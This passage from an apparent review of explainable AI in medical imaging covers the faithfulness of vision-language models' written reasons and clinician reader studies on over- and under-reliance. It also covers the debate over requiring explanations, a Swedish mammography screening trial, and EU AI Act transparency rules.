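Bhowal and colleagues tested only these two small models. The stronger version of the test requires inserting text into a model's own response, which companies often don't let outsiders do, so it is hard to repeat on leading commercial models.

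A weaker test is whether the answer, the stated confidence and the explanation agree. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, applied it to MedGemma-4B, Lingshu-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The models had to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from 0 to 6 that guides the patient's next steps. Their answers and explanations mostly agreed, but both were wrong on 56% to 92% of the mammograms with a readable explanation. The prompt put the answer before the explanation, so agreement may only mean that the model justified what it had already written.

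The models usually gave their chosen answer 90 to 100 points out of 100 whether they had the mammogram, a blank image, an unrelated photograph or no image, so their confidence did not show whether an answer was based on the mammogram. When the mammogram was missing or replaced, MedGemma never chose "none of the above" on this task, while InternVL chose it 91% of the time. Shuffling the answer options changed between 40% and 99% of answers. All four models are small and did worse than always choosing the most common category, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

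### When reasoning makes the answer worse

Writing out the reasons can also make a model's answers less accurate. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared short direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on five sets of medical image questions. They tested seven models: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B, Lingshu-7B, Hulu-Med-7B, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4-fast. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 comparisons. The average loss ranged from 1.4 percentage points for Grok to 14.3 for Hulu-Med.

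Wu and colleagues think the problem starts with the model's description of the image. If its first sentence misdescribes a faint shadow, everything it writes afterwards builds on that error. To test this, they gave the model two aids: the coordinates of a box around the relevant region and a description of the image by a stronger model. The table shows accuracy on SLAKE, the only one of the five datasets with such boxes.

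| Model | Direct | Step by step | Direct, both aids | Step by step, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

With both the boxes and the description, reasoning step by step no longer made three of the four models less accurate. This fits the explanation, but the description may have contained many of the answers. Boxes alone also helped, though InternVL3, Lingshu and Hulu-Med were still less accurate when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly.

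Some of the advantage of direct answers may come from ignoring the image. When the researchers removed or blacked out the images, direct answers lost less accuracy than reasoned ones, which suggests they relied more on the wording of the question. Relying on the wording would improve accuracy on a benchmark with predictable questions.

The result also may not apply to models that companies have trained to reason at length before answering. Asadi and colleagues found that this reasoning raised accuracy for the models they tested, including Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1. Accuracy also rose when the models had no images, so the improvement doesn't show that they were reading the images better.

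### Reasons that a doctor can check

The best argument for written explanations is that a doctor can compare their claims with the image. In one mammogram from the study by Nam and colleagues, the correct category was 0, meaning the patient needs further imaging. InternVL classified the mammogram as 0 but described the breast as normal, which belongs in category 1. MedGemma gave a similar description and assigned category 1. A test of accuracy alone would mark InternVL right and MedGemma wrong, and only the explanations reveal that InternVL's answer had no support and that both models missed whatever called for more imaging.

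In a study by Sharma and colleagues, three radiologists rated written reasoning about 300 chest X-rays without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human reasoning averaged 4.81, compared with 4.14 for GPT 5.2, 4.13 for MedGemma 1.5 and 3.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. For location on abnormal X-rays, GPT 5.2 scored only 3.42 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 2.96. These ratings measure whether the text is right about the image, which is useful to know even if the text did not affect the model's answer.

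A written explanation is easier to check if each statement refers to a marked region of the image, because a doctor can look there and see whether the statement is true. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,000 medical images in which experts linked each step of reasoning to a marked region, and reports that training on them improved how well models tied their reasons to the image. Checking still takes time, and readers may skip it if the explanation is fluent.

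Asadi and colleagues propose an automated check that sends the model the same question with and without the image and compares the responses. If the responses barely differ, the answer probably doesn't depend on the image. In a companion study of models for heart imaging, a system built around such comparisons eliminated mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy. The check can detect when an answer doesn't depend on an X-ray, but not when the model uses the X-ray and describes it incorrectly.

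## What do doctors and patients do when the AI is wrong and explains itself?

An explanation can protect a patient only if somebody reads it and acts on it correctly. Readers can over-rely on the AI by following wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. If the AI is usually right, average accuracy still rises, which can hide the increase in over-reliance.

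Researchers examine this in reader studies, in which people diagnose a fixed set of images with different kinds of help. The most informative studies include cases where the AI is wrong and report the results for those cases separately.

### A model that took old age for pneumonia

The best-known experiment of this kind tested whether heatmaps would help clinicians notice a faulty model. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

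In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, each participant saw two cases without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to an article in The Hospitalist. The researchers deliberately biased the predictions in three of those six cases. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which the model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. To make the heatmaps, the researchers trained a network to predict age from X-rays and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The maps therefore highlighted bones, which lose density with age, rather than the lungs.

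Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from the standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with heatmaps. Predictions from the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not undo the harm. By these figures, if about one prediction in five came from the biased model, the harm would cancel the benefit of the standard model's predictions without heatmaps.

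Clinicians do not seem to have treated these heatmaps as a warning, even though the maps showed the model relying on the collarbones, where no clinician looks for pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour's explanation is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". To use the map, a clinician would have to notice that the colours lie on bone, work out that the model may be responding to age, and then discard a prediction that could still happen to be right. Clinicians may also have blamed the odd colours on a poor map and kept trusting the model.

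The participants were hospital clinicians reading short case histories, and each saw only a few biased predictions. Radiologists who used the same software every day might come to recognise a recurring pattern. But many people who act on X-rays are not radiologists, and the experiment provides no evidence that a heatmap will let them catch a biased model case by case.

### Lay people and written reasons

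Patients now photograph their own skin and ask software for advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how people without medical training respond to that advice. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

Each of 623 participants judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also got a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by the vision-language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the participants' judgements without AI.

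| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of help rank in the same order in every column. Those that did the most good when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so none of them made people better at telling good advice from bad. Written reasons had the best average only because the AI was right five times out of six. Wrong written reasons did more harm than wrong predictions shown alone, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

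A separate classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V supplied reasons for whatever the classifier had decided, so the text could sound convincing even when the classifier was wrong. In one example, the classifier called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and the explanation included "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Dermatologists teach the public to look for this warning sign, and a lay reader could hardly tell that it was too weak here to suggest melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the signs cited in the texts were rarely made up. More often, they were only partly present or hard to see.

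Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people did better if the explanation was text than if it was a heatmap or a set of similar images. Fluent text apparently persuaded people even when it contained little useful information.

GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions to it may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model's explanations might describe the mole more accurately or include more doubt, but they might also be more persuasive when the diagnosis is wrong. The participants were judging pictures of strangers' skin, so they may have thought less carefully than people worried about a mole of their own.

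### Did the physicians resist the errors?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to look at photographs of skin diseases and type in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers conclude that medical training protected them, because physicians check the AI's reasons against what they already know.

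The explanation is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy is weak evidence for it. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 points even if every physician had copied it. Accuracy was also less sensitive to wrong advice because physicians typed in a diagnosis, so they could replace one wrong answer with another. When the only choices are melanoma and a harmless mole, anyone who switches to the AI's wrong answer gives up a right one.

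The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, a fairer comparison than lay people judging moles. More students than physicians counted as deferential, meaning they were right only on images where the AI was right. But this measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A physician who ignores the AI, is right 11.5% of the time, and sees two images with wrong advice has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting both wrong and so being counted as deferential.

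The same problem affects another finding in the study, that deferential people did worse before they saw any advice. Among lay people, the deferential group's unaided accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Weaker readers may well defer more, but the definition of deferential would produce some gap even if nobody deferred.

The physicians also under-relied on the AI, resisting a lot of correct advice as well as wrong advice. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points, to about 33%, but a physician who had copied the AI every time would have reached about 79%. Counting all three diagnoses, their accuracy with AI was about 60%, so they often listed the right answer without putting it first.

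Physicians gained the most from predictions alone and the least from predictions with written reasons, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of predictions alone to 4.4 points in favour of written reasons, so the study doesn't establish which is better for physicians. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reported that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" but didn't mention that the difference was not significant.

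When the AI gave written reasons, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when to be unsure can ask a specialist, and a count of correct diagnoses doesn't measure that benefit.

Other evidence suggests that persuasive text can also sway health professionals. In 2024, researchers compared heatmaps, written explanations and a combination of the two with 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays. Written explanations increased over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), who studied radiologists, however, argue that reasons in ordinary language can help physicians understand and verify a diagnosis, and that most earlier work neglected how such explanations affect decisions.

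### Rejecting advice that was right

The evidence on explanations is more favourable in studies of brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024; final version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 people to look for bleeding on head CT scans. Every participant read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

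Under-reliance on correct advice did more harm than over-reliance on wrong advice, and was associated with high uncertainty. Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with a bleed. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 participants in the published trial were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

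According to Yesil, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With that help, a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time. But the 1.84 combines the effects of the correct advice and the annotations, so it doesn't measure what the annotations added.

Neither Gaube and colleagues, in their abstract, nor Yesil, in his or her account, says whether a model or an expert drew the annotations. If experts drew them, the trial shows the effect of accurate markings, and a heatmap from a real network might have less effect. The annotations also differ in purpose from the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment, because an annotation points to a supposed bleed and a doctor can check that spot for blood.

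An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, also found that annotated advice helped when it was correct. The benefit appeared among the 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. The 106 radiologists were already accurate in most cases and had little room to improve. The analysis included only six cases per person.

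*Calibrating Reliance* extends the finding about under-reliance to other fields. More than 300 medical professionals took part in six simulated diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average. Their reliance on the AI was appropriate less than half the time, and ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice.

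This may be partly because people combine evidence badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own judgments.

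Suppose 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, which is odds of 1 to 19. A radiologist sees a faint line on the X-ray that makes a collapse four times as likely, and the AI's score also multiplies the odds by four. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 19, or a 46% chance of a collapse. But if the AI's score is based on the same faint line, it adds little, and the combined factor might be 5 instead of 16, which gives odds of 5 to 19, or a 21% chance. A radiologist who ignores this overlap will overestimate the chance of a collapse when the AI agrees.

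A heatmap could in principle help by showing whether the AI responded to the same line or to something the radiologist had missed. Agarwal and colleagues studied the effect of predictions, so their experiment doesn't show whether radiologists would use a heatmap that way.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on explanations that dermatologists had written for images of moles and melanomas. In each image, the classifier labelled and outlined the sign it detected with the highest confidence.

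Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with only the classifier's predictions, then diagnosed the same images about three weeks later with explanations added. The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). A gain of 2.8 points on 16 images is less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Explanations also helped some sonographers and hurt others in the study by Nicolson and colleagues.

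The explanations always came second, so practice or memory of the images could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues cite radiology research to argue that physicians remember medical images poorly, which makes memory a less likely cause. But the study has no group that saw the images twice without explanations. Among the 25 dermatologists tested on site with a dedicated eye tracker, the gain was 2.3 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.31).

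In the eye-tracking data, readers shown a prediction without an explanation stopped their eyes at an average of 14.2 points on the screen when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Readers therefore looked longer when they disagreed, as one would want, but eye movements can't show whether they were reconsidering the mole or puzzling over the explanation.

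The dermatologists also disagreed with the classifier a little less often when it gave explanations, in 95 of 753 recorded cases compared with 109 without them. Since the classifier was more accurate than they were, some of their improvement may have come from following it more often. The study doesn't report their accuracy separately for the classifier's right and wrong predictions, so it can't show whether the explanations also made wrong predictions more persuasive.

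### How good is the evidence?

Most studies of how clinicians use explanations are smaller than these. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 of them, found in searches up to November 2025. The median number of clinicians was ten. The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and eight at low risk. They automatically gave the worst rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, so the ratings partly reflect size.

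Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it, and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions found an improvement. The review counts more trust as a positive result, but trust helps only when the AI is reliable. If the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had trusted the biased model more, that would have counted as a positive result in a study that measured only trust.

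The results on diagnosis have a different weakness. Some studies compare diagnosis using both AI predictions and explanations with diagnosis without AI, so the benefit may come from the predictions. In one study with a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps added only 0.8 points of the six-point gain, which was not a statistically significant improvement over predictions alone.

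Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians against wrong advice:

| Effect on safety | Studies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 2 |
| Mixed | 1 |
| None | 1 |
| Negative | 2 |

Both positive results came from systems designed to make clinicians think again. One deliberately made the advice harder to use, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like the two sides in a court case. In one of the negative studies, the researchers chose cases in which the AI was wrong, and clinicians went along with it in 86% of them. In the other, which had 28 participants and a low risk of bias, more detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy.

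The review also describes one study in a working emergency department, where 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps in real time. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. So in a hospital, the explanation may neither help nor mislead anyone.

Asking clinicians whether an explanation is clear is a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it. Ud Din and colleagues report that what 27 ophthalmologists understood often differed from what they thought they understood. The largest study in the review had 118 participants, so the review doesn't include the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which was larger. Adding it would strengthen the evidence that explanations don't reliably protect against wrong advice.

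### Why the experiments disagree

One reason is that the AI's accuracy differs, or that the researchers report it in different ways. If the AI is right for a share *a* of the images, and advice adds *g* points when it is right and costs *h* points when it is wrong, the overall change in accuracy is

change = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *h*.

In the experiment with lay people, written reasons added 4.8 points more than bare predictions when the AI was right and took away 6.5 points more when it was wrong. If people respond the same way however accurate the AI is, written reasons give a better average than bare predictions when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so written reasons look helpful there, but they would look harmful with an AI that was right half the time.

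The same arithmetic affects the dispute over whether under-reliance or over-reliance is worse. Suppose the AI is right about 40 of 50 scans, and a reader rejects 10% of its right advice and accepts 30% of its wrong advice. The reader makes four errors from under-reliance and three from over-reliance. Under-reliance causes more errors in total, even though the reader is three times as likely to err when the advice is wrong. If the AI were right about only 30 scans, the same habits would produce three errors from under-reliance and six from over-reliance. A finding that under-reliance is the bigger problem therefore applies to an AI about as accurate as the one in the experiment, and an AI's accuracy may be different at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

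Counting errors also treats missed abnormalities and false alarms as equally serious. *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* tested 30 radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers from the UK's National Health Service on 150 head CT scans, 98 of which had a critical abnormality. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, while their specificity fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. If the same changes held for 1,000 scans, 50 of them abnormal, the readers would find three or four more abnormal scans and raise about 53 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed abnormality does and what follows a false alarm.

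Expertise also matters, but the contrast between lay people and physicians oversimplifies its effect. *Do as AI say* found that physicians at all levels often failed to dismiss wrong advice, and that those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with advice in general. It made no difference whether the researchers labelled the advice as coming from an AI or a colleague. This suggests that some over-reliance on AI is ordinary deference to a second opinion.

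Inexperienced readers also have the most to gain. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of collapsed lung, cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, and a mammography study from Cologne in which inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. A hospital can't remove the risk by giving the software only to the people who benefit, since they are largely the people most likely to be misled. Experienced doctors can need help too. In the pneumothorax study's own data, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. Among the dermatologists tested by Chanda and colleagues, years of experience had no clear relation to how much they gained from explanations.

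Whether readers can check an explanation probably matters more than their seniority. When an annotation marks a spot on a head CT scan, the reader can look there for blood. A layperson who reads that a mole is asymmetrical can see some asymmetry in the photograph but doesn't know how much is normal. In Jabbour's experiment, the heatmap highlighted bones, and clinicians had to infer from this that the model was using age. Explanations seem to help most when they point to evidence that readers can judge for themselves, which depends on both the reader and the task. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same readers explanations that differ only in how easy they are to check.

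### Asking for the reader's own diagnosis first

A reader who sees the AI's answer first may look for signs that support it and stop once they find some. One remedy, which Xu and colleagues recommend, is to ask for the reader's own diagnosis before showing the AI's. Zewe reports that the researchers also suggest the AI should then point out other conditions to consider instead of arguing at length for one.

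Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two orders. Some made a diagnosis alone and then saw the AI's advice. The rest saw the advice with the image, then reconsidered their diagnosis after the software hid the advice. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, differing by about half a point for lay people (p = 0.65) and two points for physicians (p = 0.57).

The researchers recommend asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, mainly because of the results on deference. Showing the advice first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, but this was not statistically significant after adjustment for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written reasons. Because assignment was random, a difference in skill is unlikely to explain that increase. It supports being careful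 with written reasons, but it is not the "clear evidence" for asking people first that the researchers call it.

A 2026 mammography experiment was designed to measure the effect of order more closely. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how radiologists read mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers secretly made 30% of the AI's recommendations wrong but believable by moving them one category on a scale like BI-RADS. They tested whether radiologists followed advice given before they made a decision and, separately, whether they revised decisions they had already made.

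According to the full headline, AI can also "make the error more persuasive". Altering the recommendations lets the researchers control the errors, but it may make the test of the heatmaps unfair, because a heatmap made for the model's original output can't reveal an error added afterwards. Heatmaps for the model's own errors might look different, although the chest X-ray results of Chapagai and colleagues give little reason to expect this.

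Asking people to decide before they see the AI's opinion also doesn't make them accept good advice, and may make them more attached to their own answer. All the participants in *Calibrating Reliance* decided first, and they still ignored right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order contributed. Whether to ask first probably depends on the skill of the reader and the reliability of the AI. It makes sense when a skilled reader has an unreliable AI, because the reader's independent judgement is worth protecting, but when a weak reader has a strong AI, a first diagnosis takes time and adds little.

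Recording the reader's own diagnosis first has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on these results, because the software can then detect when its advice has changed the reader's mind. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large change could automatically trigger a second human opinion. Colleagues would then spend their time on the cases where the AI changed the diagnosis, which include both its most helpful corrections and its most damaging errors. The hospital could later compare the reader's answers before and after the advice with the final diagnosis, and learn whether its staff rely on the software too much or too little.

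## Should an explanation be required before a classifier is used?

Explanations have a poor record as a check on individual decisions, and reader studies provide little evidence that explanations protect people from following wrong advice. Some researchers conclude that regulators should stop asking for explanations and instead ask for proof that a classifier helps patients. Others think this proof is necessary but not enough.

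### The case against a requirement

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised current explanation methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Suppose a heatmap highlights part of the lung on an X-ray flagged for pneumonia. The doctor can see where the colour is, but not whether the network responded to cloudiness in the lung, the edge of the heart beside it or a texture that no person would notice. The doctor has to guess, and will usually assume that the network responded to what a doctor would look for. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), who argue for explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, report that Ghassemi and colleagues accept them for studying a model's general behaviour but reject them for individual patients.

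Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a broader case the same year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, which criticizes post-hoc explanations but not models that people can read directly. They say post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. They add that changing a few pixels can completely change an explanation, which would make doctors doubt it.

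They also doubt that explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake. Such an explanation only imitates the model, as Rudin also objects, so it can mislead investigators about the cause. Medical software often combines several models, and investigators would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

Finally, they argue that a requirement could make models worse. If regulators approved only models that a simple explanation can approximate well, developers might have to give up the most complex ones, which may be the most accurate for images. The size of this risk depends on how strict the rule is. Software can produce a heatmap for almost any network, so requiring only a heatmap would exclude hardly any models and guarantee very little. Requiring a faithful explanation would guarantee more, but it could exclude accurate models, and regulators would first need an agreed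 way to measure faithfulness.

Babic and colleagues make one exception, for software that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines. They would require a model that people can understand, even if it is less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. Software that reorders a queue of unread scans raises a milder version of the same fairness concern, since moving one patient up moves others down.

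### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Opponents of a requirement argue that medicine can rely on treatments that pass good tests, whether or not anyone can explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent its return, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Doctors' own judgement is also hard to inspect, because the reasons a radiologist gives after making a diagnosis may not be what led to it.

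Babic and colleagues add that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. These doctors trust a drug because a regulator and other experts have examined the evidence, and they could come to trust a classifier in the same way.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the X-ray machine is a better comparison. Only trained specialists may operate one, and they have to know something about how it works because it can fail in ways they need to control. Cinà and colleagues also think that medicine should try to find out how drugs work, rather than treat ignorance of this as something to imitate.

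A more serious weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while an image classifier's input depends on the scanner, the software that processes the image and how staff position the patient. A drug's effect also varies between patients, but it doesn't depend on which scanner the hospital uses. When Chapagai and colleagues applied a network, unchanged, to X-rays from another American hospital, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell almost to zero.

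This weakness only partly supports requiring explanations. A hospital can detect a collapse in sensitivity by comparing the software's output with final diagnoses, but not by looking at a heatmap. With an explanation, the developers might have suspected that the network relied on something local, such as a marker, and known what to test before the move. The difference between drugs and classifiers is mainly a reason to measure performance again at each hospital.

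### What the defenders want explanations for

The two sides largely agree that explanations are useful during development. Cinà and colleagues point out that clinical trials are slow, expensive and often unsuccessful, so developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before starting one. For example, DeGrave and colleagues showed without a trial that the COVID-19 classifiers they audited responded to markers. Babic and colleagues also accept that explanations can give researchers ideas to test, but they object to making explanations a condition of sale.

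Cinà and colleagues concede much of the criticism of explanations for single patients when the input is an image. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a heatmap that highlights a kidney doesn't show whether the network recognised a kidney. They think explanations work better for health records, where each input has a clear meaning. If the explanation gives a patient's blood sugar as the main reason for a prediction, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense.

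Cinà and colleagues suggest that doctors who notice odd explanations could report them and so expose a general fault. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps that highlighted bones did not undo the harm from a biased model, which suggests that a hospital shouldn't count on this. Cinà and colleagues also answer the objection that people misread explanations. They argue that researchers misuse p-values too, and that the remedy is better training. But a p-value has a known meaning when used properly, whereas nobody has yet shown that a trained doctor can use a heatmap to tell a classifier's right flags from its wrong ones.

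*FUTURE-AI*, a guideline that Lekadir and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, lists six principles for medical AI: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. It was written by 117 experts from 50 countries. Under the guideline, developers should work out with users whether an explanation is needed and what kind, so it does not require one for every classifier. If one is needed, they should test whether it is correct and how it affects the users' work. This is sensible advice, and few of the products and studies described so far would meet it. However, it rests on expert consensus about good practice, not on evidence that explanations improve care.

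Another argument is that patients should be able to contest a diagnosis. Ploug and Holm (2020) wrote that to do this, a patient would need to know what data the system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the software and the staff divided the work. A hospital could supply nearly all of that without a heatmap. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) go further and argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

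Informed consent supports a similar conclusion. Suppose a classifier flags a patient's scan and the patient has to decide whether to have a biopsy. Being told that about one in three of these flags at this hospital turns out to be right would help with that decision, but a coloured patch on the scan probably wouldn't unless a doctor could say what it meant.

Doctors also need to be able to contest the output. Among the critics, Babic and colleagues usefully propose letting users alter the input and see whether the output changes. A radiologist who suspected that the model had flagged an X-ray because of a chest drain could cover the drain in the image and run the model again, as an auditor would to test a marker.

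A harder argument to rebut is that doctors are responsible for the reports they sign, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for relying on a score whose basis nobody can inspect. But an unfaithful explanation makes this worse, because the doctor is then responsible for accepting reasons that had nothing to do with the score.

Some defenders of the requirement argue that it would lead to better results. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time alone. One model is right 90% of the time, but doctors distrust it and follow it for only 40% of patients. Another is right 86% of the time, and doctors follow it for 80% of patients because they can see how it works. If they choose those patients at random, the first model brings them to 81% (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 75) and the second to about 84%, so the less accurate model helps more patients. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also traces the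 problem with opaque models to two practical questions, whether a model will work beyond its training data and whether doctors and machines decide well together. Both can be measured, so this part of the dispute is more about evidence than principle.

### A trial with 106,000 women

The critics propose testing what happens to patients instead. The best recent example for medical images is a Swedish breast screening trial, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

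The researchers then waited to see which women received a cancer diagnosis between screenings. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or before the next screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

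False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown 44% fewer readings. Establishing these results did not require examining how the network worked internally.

The trial is less conclusive about whether the women were better off. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This rules out the 20% increase that the trial was designed to exclude, but does not show a reduction. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Finding some of those early may save lives, but others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and it will take longer follow-up to tell.

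The trial also didn't test AI without explanations, because radiologists saw the software's marks. Those marks may have helped, had no effect or occasionally misled them, and the trial can't separate the marks' effect from that of the risk score.

The trial also provides little evidence about how a later version of the software would perform. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined. A company can retrain its model several times in that period, and retrained copies with the same average score can fail on different patients. Repeating a trial of this size for each version would be impractical.

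The trial took place only in Sweden, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with other machines or less experienced staff would need its own check. Even in Sweden, the AI could perform poorly on a rare type of tumour without much effect on the average result, since a type that made up 5% of the 420 cancers in the AI group would account for only 21 cases.

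The case for explanations is strongest when they are used to audit a classifier. Cinà and colleagues argue that clinical validation alone can't prevent a loss of control over the software. An audit using explanations might suggest which scanners or tumours could cause errors, and a hospital could then collect examples and measure how well the classifier does on them.

### What the law asks for in late 2026

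The European Union's AI Act classes most diagnostic imaging software as high-risk because medical device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The Act therefore doesn't clearly require a heatmap or any other explanation of a single decision.

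Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article gives interpretation tools as one example of what can help.

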